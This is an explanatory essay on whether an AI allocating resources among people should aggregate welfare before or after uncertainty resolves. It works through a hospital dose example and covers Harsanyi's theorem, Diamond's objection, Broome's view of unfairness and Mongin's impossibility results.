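# Should an AI judge its choices before or after uncertainty resolves?

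## What it means to judge a choice before or after uncertainty resolves

Evaluating a choice that affects several people under uncertainty requires combining its effects across people and across possible outcomes. The order of these two steps can change which option ranks best. Welfare economists, who rank policies by the well-being of the people they affect, call one order *ex ante* (Latin for "from before") and the other *ex post* ("from after"). Philosophers and computer scientists use the same terms. The designers of an AI system that serves more than one person also have to choose an order.

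Suppose an AI system in a hospital controls the last dose of a drug. Two patients, Ann and Bob, need it equally and would benefit equally, and half a dose would help neither. The AI can give the dose to Ann, or it can toss a fair coin and give it to Ann on heads and to Bob on tails. Bradley and Stefánsson (2023), in *Fairness and risk attitudes*, describe the same problem with a single donated kidney, and note that many people think a fair lottery is better than simply picking a patient. In the table below, utility is a number for how well off a person is, and a patient has a utility of 1 with the dose and 0 without it.

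| Option | Patient | Heads (probability ½) | Tails (probability ½) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toss the coin | Ann | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Toss the coin | Bob | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Give to Ann | Ann | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Give to Ann | Bob | 0 | 0 | 0 |

### The basic terms

A *state* is one full way the uncertainty could turn out, which AI writers often call a branch. The two states here are heads and tails. The outright gift does not depend on the coin, but the table lists both states for it so that readers can compare the options column by column.

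A *prospect* is an option described by what each person gets in each state. The table shows two prospects, each a block of four numbers. In each block, a row gives one patient's own prospect and a column gives both patients' outcomes in one state.

*Expected utility* is the average of the possible outcomes' utilities, weighted by the outcomes' probabilities. If the AI tosses the coin, Bob's expected utility is ½ × 0 + ½ × 1 = 0.5. His utility after the toss will be 0 or 1, never 0.5, and much of the later argument depends on this.

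Comparing Ann's and Bob's numbers makes sense only if a 1 for Ann means as much well-being as a 1 for Bob. Fleurbaey (2009), in *Assessing risky social situations*, makes the stronger assumption that the utilities contain everything relevant about the final situation. On that assumption, if Bob values having had a fair chance even though he lost, his utility under heads should be slightly higher than his utility under the outright gift, but the table lists both as 0.

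Three principles connect these terms to a ranking of the options.

*State dominance* holds that if two options are equally good in every state, they are equally good overall, and if one is better in every state, it is better overall. On heads, Ann gets the dose under both the toss and the gift. On tails, Bob gets it under the toss and Ann gets it under the gift, but these outcomes are equally good because the patients are equally deserving. State dominance therefore implies that the toss and the gift are equally good overall. Fleurbaey defends the principle by imagining an adviser who shares the decision-maker's view of every outcome and also knows the true state. If one option is better in every state, the decision-maker can work out what the adviser would recommend without asking, and would be foolish to ignore it.

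Under the *independence axiom*, a preference between two options does not change when each is mixed, with the same probability, with the same third option. If giving to Ann and giving to Bob are equally good, mixing each half and half with giving to Ann leaves the first option unchanged and turns the second into the coin toss. When the axiom also applies to ties, the coin toss can be no better than giving to Ann outright. Independence is one of the axioms behind expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under risk. State dominance is less demanding, and Mongin and Pivato point out in *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty* that many theories that abandon expected utility still include state dominance.

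Anyone who thinks the toss is strictly better than the gift therefore has to either give up both principles or describe the outcomes differently. This ranking is called a *Diamond preference*, after the economist Peter Diamond, who used it in 1967 to object to an argument for utilitarianism.

The *ex ante Pareto principle* holds that if every person expects to do better under one option, that option is better. It doesn't rank the toss against the gift, because Ann expects more from the gift and Bob expects more from the toss. But suppose the hospital also has enough of a weaker drug to treat both patients, which would bring each of them to 0.4 for certain. Ann and Bob each expect 0.5 from the toss, so the principle ranks the toss above the weaker drug, even though the toss is sure to leave one of them with nothing.

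### Two orders of calculation

A rule that favours equality can illustrate the two orders. This one adds up the square roots of the patients' utilities. Square roots rise steeply near zero and then flatten, so a gain counts for more when it goes to someone badly off. Moving 0.1 of utility from a patient at 0.9 to a patient at 0.1 raises the score from about 1.26 to 1.34. Since utility already measures how good things are for each person, the curve reflects a concern about distribution, not anyone's dislike of gambling.

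*Ex ante evaluation* first works out each person's expected utility and then judges how those expectations are distributed:

- Toss: √0.5 + √0.5 ≈ 1.41
- Give to Ann: √1 + √0 = 1

*Ex post evaluation* first judges the distribution of utility in each state and then averages those judgments by probability:

- Toss: ½(√1 + √0) + ½(√0 + √1) = 1
- Give to Ann: ½(√1 + √0) + ½(√1 + √0) = 1

So the toss wins clearly ex ante and ties ex post. If W is the rule, u is the list of everyone's utilities and E is the expectation, ex ante evaluation computes W(E[u]) and ex post evaluation computes E[W(u)].

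The two calculations can do more than disagree about a tie; they can rank options in opposite orders. The weaker drug leaves both patients at 0.4 for certain, so it scores √0.4 + √0.4 ≈ 1.26 on either calculation. That is below the toss's ex ante score of 1.41 and above its ex post score of 1. An AI that evaluates ex post would therefore hand out the weaker drug, although both patients expect to do better from the toss. Adler and Sanchirico (2006), in *Inequality and Uncertainty*, build the same conflict from a policy that gives 900 units of well-being to one of two people at random and another that gives each of them 400 for certain. They accept the ex post verdict where the concern for equality is strong enough, and observe that whichever way the random policy turns out, one person would have been better off with the 400.

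Their other example involves a policy with uncertain effects rather than a deliberate lottery. In one of two equally likely states, the policy leaves Jim at 4 and June at 0. In the other, it leaves Jim at 9 and June at 4. The status quo keeps both at 3.7. Under the square-root rule, the status quo scores 3.85 either way, while the policy scores 3.96 ex ante and 3.5 ex post. The rule therefore favors the policy only when applied ex ante.

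How much the orders differ depends on the rule. The next table gives scores for the dose case under four rules. The geometric mean, also known as Nash welfare, is here the square root of the product of the two patients' utilities. The minimum is the worse-off patient's utility.

| Rule | Toss, ex ante | Toss, ex post | Give to Ann, either order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sum of square roots | 1.41 | 1 | 1 |
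| Geometric mean | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Minimum | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

If a rule simply adds up people's well-being, it makes no difference whether it adds before or after taking expectations, because the expectation of a sum equals the sum of the expectations. Adler and Sanchirico show that among rules that treat people alike and count any gain to someone as an improvement, only this utilitarian sum gives the same value in both orders for every possible prospect, so anyone who wants to give extra weight to equality has to choose an order.

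The choice between ex ante and ex post evaluation also affects what an algorithm can achieve. In *Fair Prophets*, Dütting, Feldman and Molina (2026) compare an allocator that must commit resources to claims one at a time, before it sees later ones, with a "prophet" who knows all the claims in advance. If the allocator knows the probability distributions the claims come from, it can always secure half of the prophet's ex ante score. For rules that favour the worst off more strongly than the geometric mean does, the best ex post guarantee is 1/n of the prophet's score, where n is the number of claimants.

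In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error to collect reward, the two orders have names. "Scalarised expected returns" averages first and then applies the rule, while "expected scalarised returns" applies the rule to each complete run and then averages. *It's a matter of timescale* (Mertens, Alegre and colleagues, 2026) describes both and treats the choice between them as dependent on circumstances. A company that processes thousands of videos a day cares about its averages, whereas a patient who undergoes a treatment once gets only one outcome. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) similarly recommends averaging first if the same user keeps coming back, and scoring each run first if every run serves somebody new.

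This is sensible, but repetition supports the ex ante order less than it seems to. Suppose that Ann and Bob both return next week, when there is again only one dose, and that their utilities add up over the two weeks. Tossing a coin each week leaves them at (2, 0), (1, 1) or (0, 2), with probabilities ¼, ½ and ¼. The ex post score on the two-week totals averages about 1.71 for the tosses, against 1.41 for giving Ann the dose both times. An ex post evaluator now has a reason to toss, but only because the results may even out. Taking turns without a coin scores 2, whoever goes first.

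### Aggregation and timing

Both methods apply at the moment of choice, when nobody knows how the coin will land. Adler and Sanchirico warn against reading "ex post" to mean that the evaluator waits to see what happens. The ex post calculation above used the probability of heads, which would be pointless if the result were already known. They suggest "expected individual well-being" and "expected social welfare" as clearer names, and keep the old ones only because they are standard in the literature. *Ex-ante versus Ex-post* (2026) explains that in work on fair division, "ex post" fairness often means a requirement that every possible outcome must meet, with no averaging.

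A separate question does concern time. Once the AI has learned something, should it carry out the plan that looked best at the start or choose again?

Suppose the AI tosses the coin and it lands tails, so the plan is to give Bob the dose. The AI could now redo the ex ante calculation. Giving Bob the dose would leave the patients with expectations of 0 and 1, for a score of 1, while a new toss would score 1.41. An AI that evaluates ex ante and always chooses afresh would toss again, and keep tossing, because the arithmetic is the same after every toss. An AI that evaluates ex ante and keeps to its plan would toss once and give Bob the dose. The two AIs agree about aggregation, since both judge people's expectations rather than outcomes, and differ only about timing.

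The questions can also arise separately. If a sealed machine tosses the coin and releases the dose in one step, the agent cannot reconsider later, so the only question is about aggregation. An agent that serves a single person has no distribution to judge, but it may still have to decide whether to keep to a plan after receiving news. Some AI theorists defend "updateless" agents, which follow the plan that was best by their original probabilities, whatever they have learned since.

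The question of which standard of fairness to use is easily confused with the question of when to judge, because "ex ante" can describe either one. *When Fair Isn't Fair* (Andreoni, Aydin and colleagues, 2018) reports a laboratory experiment on people who choose one way before uncertainty resolves and reverse their choice afterward. Subjects most commonly "select the ex ante fair alternative ex ante", where the first "ex ante" names a standard of fairness and the second a time.

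### Why the order matters for a machine

A doctor can leave this question unsettled and decide case by case. Designers of an AI system often have to settle it earlier, when they write the objective that the system will learn to pursue, and they do not all settle it the same way. Fan, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, consider an agent with two users and a choice much like the one between the coin and the weaker drug. One policy gives a reward of 1 to one user at random and nothing to the other. A second gives each user slightly less than 0.5 for certain. They score policies ex post, by the geometric mean, and so choose the second. They score ex post because the ex ante order would count a policy as fair even if it were unfair in every run.

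Siddique, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning*, choose the ex ante order, also for fairness. They argue that maximising expected welfare cannot guarantee fair treatment because the welfare rule is non-linear. Non-linearity explains why the two orders give different answers, but it isn't evidence that the ex ante answer is the fair one. A designer who worries about Bob going home with nothing could cite the same non-linearity to support Fan and colleagues.

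Such a choice can be hard to undo. Siddique and colleagues describe the policies of deployed agents as often rigid and costly to adapt. Their own method adjusts a trained agent's behaviour without retraining it, but someone must still specify the welfare objective. Not every developer relies on a formula. In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic says it wants its Claude models to have judgment that can find the best action in situations that rules "might fail to anticipate". A model trained in that way has no square-root rule to apply to Ann and Bob, but its training still gives it dispositions that may lead it to choose the coin or the weaker drug.

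## Harsanyi's theorem and Diamond's objection, 1955 to 1991

The utilitarian sum ranks choices the same way ex ante and ex post. In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi argued that a rational judge who respects unanimous preferences must use such a sum. If he was right, nobody needs to choose between ex ante and ex post evaluation, because any rule that makes the two differ breaks a requirement that a reasonable judge would accept. In 1967 Diamond challenged this argument with the coin-toss example.

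### The aggregation theorem

The classical theorems of welfare economics took for granted that people know what they will get. Harsanyi instead started from expected utility theory, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern had recently developed for individual choice under risk, and applied it to a whole society. His theorem concerns options that may lead to several outcomes with known probabilities, and it has three premises:

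- Each person ranks the options as expected utility theory requires.
- The social judge, meaning whoever ranks the options on behalf of the group, does so too.
- The judge respects the ex ante Pareto principle, including its version for ties. If everyone expects to do equally well under two options, they are equally good. If someone expects to do better under one of them and nobody expects to do worse, that option is better.

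It follows that the judge's ranking has the form

W(p) = a₁U₁(p) + a₂U₂(p) + … + aₙUₙ(p) + c

Here p is an option, U₁(p) is the first person's expected utility from it, W(p) is its social value, the weights a₁ to aₙ are positive numbers, and c is a constant. Mongin and Pivato call the premises "bread-and-butter assumptions of economics", and Harsanyi thought them "almost trivial". The theorem also assumes that everyone uses the same probabilities, which matters a great deal when people disagree about the facts.

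*Harsanyi Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* quotes the philosopher John Broome's remark that the adding "arises from the mathematics, in a not very intuitive fashion". A short calculation with Ann, Bob and the drug makes it easier to see. Let the social value of treating nobody be 0, of treating Ann alone be a, and of treating Bob alone be b. Suppose the hospital might also find a second dose, and compare two gambles on a fair coin.

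| Gamble | Heads | Tails | Ann's expected utility | Bob's expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One dose for certain | Ann 1, Bob 0 | Ann 0, Bob 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Two doses or none | Ann 1, Bob 1 | Ann 0, Bob 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Both patients expect 0.5 from either gamble, so by the Pareto principle the gambles are equally good. Since the judge follows expected utility theory, the top gamble is worth ½a + ½b, and the bottom one is worth half the value of treating both patients. Treating both must therefore be worth a + b, so the judge can't add value when the patients end up equal or subtract it when only one has the dose.

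The general proof works in the same way. By the Pareto principle for ties, an option's social value can depend only on people's expected utilities. If the judge mixes two options half and half, each person's expected utility from the mixture is the average of their expected utilities from the two options, and the mixture's social value is the average of the options' social values. A function that preserves averages in this way is a weighted sum plus a constant. The rest of the Pareto principle makes the weights positive. Harsanyi's own proof was incomplete, as Epstein and Segal (1992) mention in *Quadratic Social Welfare Functions*, but later writers supplied rigorous ones.

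The square-root rule violates one of the theorem's assumptions whether a judge applies it ex post or ex ante. Applied ex post, it ranks the weaker drug above the toss, which violates the Pareto principle. Applied ex ante, it ranks the toss above two outright gifts that it ranks equally, so the judge's preferences violate expected utility theory.

The premises don't make the weights equal. The weights depend partly on the utility scales. If we double all of Ann's utility numbers, her weight falls by half and the ranking stays the same. A proof of utilitarianism in the usual sense, with everyone counting equally, needs a further assumption, and *Utilitarianism with and without expected utility* includes a separate impartiality axiom. In 1955 Harsanyi accepted that different judges could arrive at different weights. He later proposed choosing the utility scales so that the weights are equal,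 but Mongin and Pivato object that none of his assumptions justifies this.

From 1969 on, the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen doubted that the utilities added up in Harsanyi's theorem measure welfare at all. Expected utility theory derives a person's utilities from her preferences among gambles. If Ann is indifferent between the weaker drug and a 40% chance of the full dose, the theory gives the weaker drug a utility of 0.4, but it may do her much more than 40% as much good if she enjoys gambling. Other scales also fit her preferences. Cubing the expected utility of every option leaves her ranking unchanged, and the original scale is special only in that it preserves the formula for expected utility. Mongin and Pivato accept this but think that some critics go too far. The axioms don't guarantee that the utilities measure welfare, but they don't rule it out either, and further axioms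 could guarantee it. Hosoya's *Utilitarian Theorems and Equivalence of Utility Theories* (2023) compares these utilities with a scale that records how strong one improvement is relative to another. If the conditions for adding up both kinds of utility hold together, the two scales must coincide for every person. Hosoya finds this so surprising that he suspects one of Harsanyi's axioms is much stronger than it looks. Sen's doubt remains unresolved and weakens the claim that Harsanyi proved utilitarianism, but it doesn't support tossing the coin, since Diamond's example works even if the utilities measure welfare perfectly.

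### The impartial observer

Harsanyi had sketched another argument in 1953, and he repeated it in the 1955 paper. Someone who recommends a distribution of income may be favouring her own position. To remove this bias, she can imagine that she does not know which member of society she will turn out to be and has an equal chance of being each of them. When she imagines being Bob, she adopts Bob's preferences. If she follows expected utility theory, she ranks policies by

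W(p) = (1/n)(U₁(p) + U₂(p) + … + Uₙ(p))

Harsanyi described this as the "arithmetical mean of the utilities of all individuals in the society", in a passage that *Harsanyi's simple “proof” of utilitarianism* reproduces. The weights are now equal because the observer's chances are equal. In the hospital, she has a half chance each of being Ann or Bob. To the observer, the outright gift to Ann is worth ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = 0.5, the toss is also worth 0.5, and the weaker drug is worth 0.4.

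The philosopher John Rawls, whose "veil of ignorance" hides even more from the chooser, denied that not knowing who you are means having an equal chance of being anyone. He also rejected using expected utility in such a choice. In Harsanyi's version, an observer who has set aside all her own preferences may no longer be anyone in particular, and it is then unclear whose judgment the result expresses. The argument matters to the later debate because it treats the chance of being Bob as the same sort of thing as Bob's chance of winning a toss.

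### Diamond's example

Diamond published his two-page comment in the *Journal of Political Economy* in October 1967. Robert Strotz had used the same example or a very similar one in 1958 and 1961, presenting it as a paradox for the idea of a just distribution of income. Diamond used it against Harsanyi. With equal weights, Harsanyi's formula makes the toss and the outright gift equally good. Diamond thought the toss was better because it gives the second person a "fair shake", and he concluded that the social judge should not have to follow expected utility theory.

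Many people share this intuition. After a ship sank in 1841, a seaman named Holmes helped to force passengers out of an overloaded longboat. Epstein and Segal quote the judge at his trial, who held that the crew should have drawn lots, because lots put people with equal rights "upon an equal footing". The judge also said that lots guard against partiality and oppression. This second reason is compatible with Harsanyi's axioms. If drawing lots makes it less likely that a corrupt official will favour a friend, it leads to better outcomes, so an ordinary utilitarian can recommend it. A Diamond preference requires drawing lots to be better even when everyone knows that the person in charge is honest.

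Independence and state dominance both imply that the toss and the gift tie. A supporter of the toss might not worry much about violating them over a tie, but a small change to the example produces a conflict between strict preferences. Suppose the hospital can give Ann a biscuit with the dose, which makes her very slightly better off.

1. The judge thinks that treating Ann and treating Bob are equally good.
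2. Ann with the dose and the biscuit is slightly better than Ann with the dose alone, and therefore also slightly better than Bob with the dose alone.
3. On heads, the toss gives Ann the dose. The gift with the biscuit is better.
4. On tails, the toss gives Bob the dose. The gift with the biscuit is again better.
5. By state dominance, the gift with the biscuit is better overall than the toss.

The argument works however small the biscuit is. If the toss were better than the plain gift by any margin, some biscuit would be too small to make up the difference. So a judge who accepts state dominance can't have a Diamond preference, provided tiny improvements make only tiny differences to her ranking. Mongin and Pivato rely on the same continuity assumption to extend state dominance from strict preferences to ties. Someone who applies the square-root rule ex ante, by contrast, would prefer the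 toss to any gift that left Ann's utility below 2, twice what the dose alone gives her.

The independence axiom also leads to this result. Giving Ann the dose and a biscuit is better than giving Bob the dose. Mixing each option equally with giving Ann only the dose produces two lotteries. The first gives Ann the dose for certain and a half chance of a biscuit, and the second is the coin toss between Ann and Bob. The axiom requires the judge to prefer the first.

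Decision theories that drop independence still give the judge a tie if they keep state dominance. Rank-dependent utility, for example, lets a cautious person give extra weight to the worst outcomes of a gamble. But the judge considers heads and tails equally good, so the toss has no worst outcome and her attitude to risk makes no difference. Someone who prefers the toss must hold that its value depends on more than how good things are in each state. A state-by-state calculation uses only the columns of the table, so it misses what matters to her, which appears only in the rows.

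### Harsanyi's replies

Harsanyi responded in 1975 that welfare economists have no special exemption from Bayesian rationality, meaning the standards of expected utility theory. In his view, someone who chooses for other people should meet at least as high a standard of rationality as someone who chooses for herself. In *Bayesian decision theory and utilitarian ethics*, Harsanyi (1978) argued that policy decisions must satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory.

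Sen replied in 1976 and 1977 that this begs the question. Both sides want the judge to be rational, but they disagree about whether rationality requires the independence axiom when a choice affects several people. The usual case for the axiom is that a gambler will receive only one of the possible prizes, so the prizes she fails to win shouldn't affect the value of the one she gets. Bob's case is different because, after losing a toss, he can't complain that nobody gave him a chance, since he might have won. Mark Machina later defended a mother who tosses a coin between her two children on similar grounds. The dispute over Diamond's example is about whether a judge should care that the loser might have won, and Harsanyi's demand for high standards gives no independent reason to think the judge shouldn't.

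Sen was less sympathetic to the example in 1970. He pointed out that it has force only if we can compare people's levels of well-being, so that it makes sense to say that Ann with the dose is as well off as Bob with the dose. The utilitarian sum requires only that we can compare their gains and losses. Diamond's objection therefore depends on information that Harsanyi's formula doesn't use, and a strict utilitarian could refuse to supply it. This refusal seems strained in the hospital case, because the two patients are, by stipulation, in the same condition and would benefit equally.

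Harsanyi also replied that even if a lottery could make an allocation fairer, an official doesn't need to hold one, because a "great lottery of life" has already taken place. Each of us might have been born as anyone. He asked why a bureaucratic lottery should be fairer than "the great biological lottery produced by nature". On this view, Bob has already had his chance, because he might have been born as Ann.

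Harsanyi gave the example of a government that could use genetic engineering to reallocate people's genes at random. Most people would see no moral improvement in this over nature's allocation, and Harsanyi took that as evidence that artificial lotteries add no moral value. Sen replied that the example is worse for utilitarians, because utilitarianism treats the reallocation and the status quo as equally good, while most people are not indifferent to a compulsory reshuffle.

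Epstein and Segal go further and argue that a supporter of lotteries can reject the reshuffle. In their view, a lottery is warranted only when the judge is indifferent between the possible winners. Before birth, nobody has a stronger claim to good genes than anyone else, so a random allocation is best, and nature provides one. After birth, the claims are no longer equal, so there is no reason to draw again. For the same reason, they would reject a policy of choosing healthy people at random and forcing them to exchange an organ with someone whose own organ has failed, although a utilitarian who assumes that the operation is free of cost and risk would be indifferent to it.

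Epstein and Segal's reply deals with the genes, but it concedes more to Harsanyi than they may have wanted. Suppose an army must draft one of two people who differ only in eye colour. If the rule has always been to draft the green-eyed one, then viewed from before birth, that rule is also a lottery, because nature assigns eye colour at random. Epstein and Segal accept this. Under their axioms a random choice is better, but the randomness need not be artificial. Whether the army should hold a draw depends on whether society still thinks the two people have equal claims.

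Bob has had no chance at the dose unless his birth counts as a draw for it. But if birth counts, we can defend almost any privilege in the same way, including a hospital's policy of always treating its donors' children first. Most people who prefer the toss seem to think that birth was not a draw for the dose, and Harsanyi does not show in his reply that they are mistaken.

### Accidents of birth and life chances

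Harsanyi's appeal to nature works only if a chance of being someone else is as good as a real chance for the person one already is. In *Generalized Utilitarianism and Harsanyi's Impartial Observer Theorem*, which appeared in its final form in 2010, Grant, Kajii and colleagues (2009) show that he had assumed this without stating it. They distinguish identity lotteries, or "accidents of birth", which exist only in the observer's imagination, from outcome lotteries, or "life chances", which real people face. Here are two ways for the observer to have an even chance of the dose:

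- The hospital gives the dose to Ann, and the observer has a half chance of being Ann and a half chance of being Bob.
- The hospital tosses a coin, and the observer knows that she will be Ann.

Harsanyi's observer values both at 0.5. But when the hospital gives the dose to Ann outright, one of the people the observer might become has no chance of getting it, and she could reasonably care about that.

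Grant and colleagues therefore ask people to satisfy independence only for the lotteries that they themselves face. Ann and Bob must satisfy it for outcome lotteries, and the observer must satisfy it for identity lotteries. When she imagines being a particular person, she still has to adopt that person's preferences. These assumptions, with some technical conditions, lead to the formula

V = z₁φ₁(U₁) + z₂φ₂(U₂) + … + zₙφₙ(Uₙ)

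where z₁ is the observer's chance of being the first person, U₁ is that person's expected utility under the policy, and φ₁ is a function that rises with U₁ but need not be a straight line. If the two identities are equally likely and φ is the square root for both patients, then:

- Toss: ½√0.5 + ½√0.5 ≈ 0.71
- Give to Ann: ½√1 + ½√0 = 0.5

These scores are half the square-root rule's ex ante scores of 1.41 and 1. The observer is in effect an ex ante evaluator. Grant and colleagues prove that she prefers life chances to accidents of birth exactly when every φ is concave, meaning that its slope never increases, as with the square root. If she is indifferent between the two, every φ is a straight line and her rule reduces to Harsanyi's utilitarian formula.

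This identifies what Harsanyi and Diamond disagree about more precisely than the exchange with Sen had, but it doesn't settle which of them is right. The same axioms also allow an observer who prefers accidents of birth. If people dread uncertainty, she might want them to know their fates from the beginning, which would give her a reason to avoid the toss. The separate functions for different people also let her account for the fact that Ann may be more comfortable with risk than Bob, which Harsanyi's formula can't do.

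An observer with a Diamond preference still violates state dominance. She thinks the toss is better than the gift, even though she has the same half chance of being the patient with the dose under the gift and after either result of the toss. The biscuit therefore remains a problem for her. In *Equally-Distributed Equivalent Utility, Ex Post Egalitarianism and Utilitarianism*, Grant, Kajii and colleagues (2011) discuss a further objection, from Fleurbaey. A drug that brought both patients to 0.5 for certain would score 0.71 under the formula, the same as the toss, although the toss is sure to leave one patient with nothing. Someone who cares about how people actually end up will find these equal scores hard to accept.

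### Unfairness as part of the outcome

Broome tried to justify the coin toss without giving up the axioms. In a 1984 article and his book *Weighing Goods* (1991), he argued that the usual table of outcomes omits unfairness. If the hospital gives the dose to Ann outright, Bob gets no chance at it, even though his claim is as strong as hers. Broome regards this unfairness as a harm to Bob, so it belongs in the description of the outcome. Suppose it lowers Bob's utility by 0.2.

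| Option | Patient | Heads | Tails | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toss the coin | Ann | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Toss the coin | Bob | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Give to Ann | Ann | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Give to Ann | Bob | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.2 |

In each state, the utilities now add up to 1 under the toss and 0.8 under the gift, so the toss is better by both state dominance and Harsanyi's sum. The argument from independence no longer applies, because "Ann has the dose after a fair toss" and "Ann has the dose because the hospital picked her" are now different outcomes.

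The judge can keep all the premises of Harsanyi's theorem only if the unfairness makes Bob himself worse off, even if he never learns how the hospital made its choice. One could instead say that unfairness makes the world worse without making anybody worse off. The judge could then still follow expected utility theory, but she would have to give up the Pareto principle, since two options might give everyone the same expected well-being but differ in fairness.

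Critics worry that if judges may describe outcomes as they please, this method can reconcile any preference with the axioms. Let h(q) be the harm to a loser who had a probability q of winning. Setting h(0) = 0.2 and h(½) = 0 gives the table above. But another judge may think that losing a toss is a cruel disappointment and that never having been in the running is no harm. She sets h(0) = 0 and h(½) = 0.2, and concludes that the hospital should pick someone without a toss. With another choice of h, a coin with a 90% bias ranks highest. All these judges satisfy independence and state dominance, and all maximise the expected sum of well-being.

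Broome's answer is to let descriptions distinguish two outcomes only if it can be rational to prefer one to the other. Descriptions can include unfairness, because it gives people a reason to care. The day of the week gives nobody such a reason, so a judge can't defend inconsistent preferences by distinguishing a dose won on a Tuesday from one won on a Wednesday.

With this restriction, the axioms again constrain what a judge can prefer. Suppose holding the toss would waste some of the drug, so the winner ends up below 1. A judge who puts the unfairness at 0.2 must prefer the toss if the winner ends up at 0.9, since 0.9 exceeds the gift's total of 0.8. If the winner ends up at 0.7, she must prefer the gift. She can't prefer the toss however much of the drug it wastes and also say that the unfairness is a small harm.

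But the restriction also weakens Harsanyi's theorem as a reply to Diamond. Before we apply the axioms, we have to decide whether Bob is harmed when the hospital never gives him a chance. Someone who thinks he is will prefer the toss, and someone who thinks he isn't will rank the options equally. The axioms are consistent with both views, so Harsanyi can no longer use them to show that Diamond's preference is irrational. He would have to argue directly that the unfairness is not a harm, and the closest he comes is his appeal to the lottery of life.

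Redefining outcomes also creates a technical problem. The proof of the theorem requires a judge who can rank mixtures of any outcomes in any proportions, including each outcome for certain. "Bob loses after a fair toss" can't happen for certain, because if Bob was certain to lose, the toss wasn't fair. Mongin and Pivato note a similar difficulty with another attempt to repair a theorem by redefining outcomes, where the redefinition conflicts with the proofs' need for a wide range of possible prospects. A defender of Broome can require the judge to rank impossible prospects along with the possible ones, but this is a demanding requirement, and it makes the premises look much less trivial than they did in 1955.

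## When people hold different beliefs: impossibility results since 1979

Harsanyi's theorem deals with coins, roulette wheels and other gambles whose probabilities everyone knows. Most decisions that affect many people involve probabilities about which reasonable people can disagree. Ann may think a new treatment will probably work, while Bob thinks it will probably fail. Leonard Savage extended expected utility theory to such cases in 1954. He showed that a person whose preferences among prospects satisfy certain axioms chooses as if she assigned a probability to every state and maximised expected utility. These *subjective* probabilities can differ between people, and when they do, Harsanyi's premises contradict one another.

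### Why the premises collide

Suppose Ann gives state 1 a probability of 0.6 and state 2 a probability of 0.4, while Bob gives them 0.4 and 0.6. The hospital must choose between treating Ann if state 1 occurs and treating her if state 2 occurs, and Bob gets nothing either way. Ann prefers to be treated in state 1 and Bob is indifferent, so a judge who respects the ex ante Pareto principle must also prefer treating Ann in state 1. If the judge follows expected utility theory, she must therefore think state 1 more likely than state 2. But if the hospital has the same choice about treating Bob, he prefers to be treated in state 2 and Ann is indifferent, so the judge must also think state 2 more likely than state 1, which is a contradiction.

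Ann's and Bob's interests do not conflict in either choice. The judge's problem arises merely from deferring to each patient about a benefit that only that patient would receive.

Aanund Hylland and Richard Zeckhauser proved an impossibility theorem of this kind in 1979, using axioms from the theory of voting. Nakamura (2025), in *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?*, summarizes their result and Mongin's later one as showing that if beliefs differ, the Pareto principle leads to dictatorship, where the judge follows one person and ignores the rest. Welfare economists found the conflict in a different way. Ross Starr in 1973 and Peter Hammond in 1981 compared a society that respects people's own expectations with one that uses its own probabilities and respects people's preferences only about final outcomes. The two societies choose differently,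 and these economists mostly favored the second. Their proofs relied on strong assumptions about goods and markets.

In 1995 Philippe Mongin showed that the conflict needs no such assumptions. His theorem, in its version for two people, has four premises:

- Ann's and Bob's preferences satisfy Savage's axioms.
- The judge's preferences satisfy them too.
- The judge respects the ex ante Pareto principle.
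- Ann and Bob rank at least one pair of outcomes the same way.

It follows that Ann and Bob have either the same utilities, apart from the choice of scale, or the same probabilities. Mongin and Pivato sketch the reason for two states. Let x₁ and x₂ be the outcomes of a prospect in the two states, and let q be the judge's probability for state 1. Her expected utility has two terms:

q·w(x₁) + (1 − q)·w(x₂)

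As in Harsanyi's theorem, the Pareto principle makes this equal to a weighted sum of Ann's and Bob's expected utilities. If their probabilities for state 1 are p and r, their utility functions are u and v, and their weights are a and b, that sum has four terms (leaving out a constant):

a·p·u(x₁) + a·(1 − p)·u(x₂) + b·r·v(x₁) + b·(1 − r)·v(x₂)

The two expressions must be equal for every prospect. When the same outcome x occurs in both states, they reduce to w(x) = a·u(x) + b·v(x). Putting this back into the judge's expected utility gives

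a·q·u(x₁) + a·(1 − q)·u(x₂) + b·q·v(x₁) + b·(1 − q)·v(x₂)

Ann's terms match only if q = p, and Bob's match only if q = r. The judge could avoid this conflict by setting a or b to zero, but she would then be ignoring one of them. If Ann and Bob have the same utilities, their terms combine, and q only has to be a weighted average of p and r. If they have the same probabilities, the result is Harsanyi's theorem.

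Dropping Savage's "sure-thing principle" may not be enough to avoid the impossibility, because Mongin and Pivato report that researchers using several different frameworks have derived the impossibility from state dominance alone. Diamond and Sen might hope to escape this way, since they already had reasons to reject the principle's counterpart, the independence axiom, for social choices. A small example shows how state dominance alone can lead to the impossibility when the judge treats people alike.

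| Prospect | State 1 (Ann, Bob) | State 2 (Ann, Bob) | Ann expects | Bob expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G | 20, −25 | −25, 20 | 2 | 2 |
| H | −20, 25 | 25, −20 | −2 | −2 |
| Status quo | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |

By the Pareto principle, G is better than the status quo and H is worse. If the judge thinks that 20 for one person and −25 for the other is no better than 0 for both, then by state dominance G is no better than the status quo. If she thinks it is better, then 25 for one and −20 for the other must also be better, since each person has 5 more, and by state dominance H is better than the status quo. Either way she violates the Pareto principle. The argument applies to both egalitarian and utilitarian judges.

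The judge could also let her ranking of outcomes depend on the state. If a climate catastrophe had nearly destroyed life on earth, for instance, she might stop caring about how income is distributed. But we could then no longer infer a unique set of probabilities from her preferences. Mongin explored this option in 1998 and ended up arguing against it.

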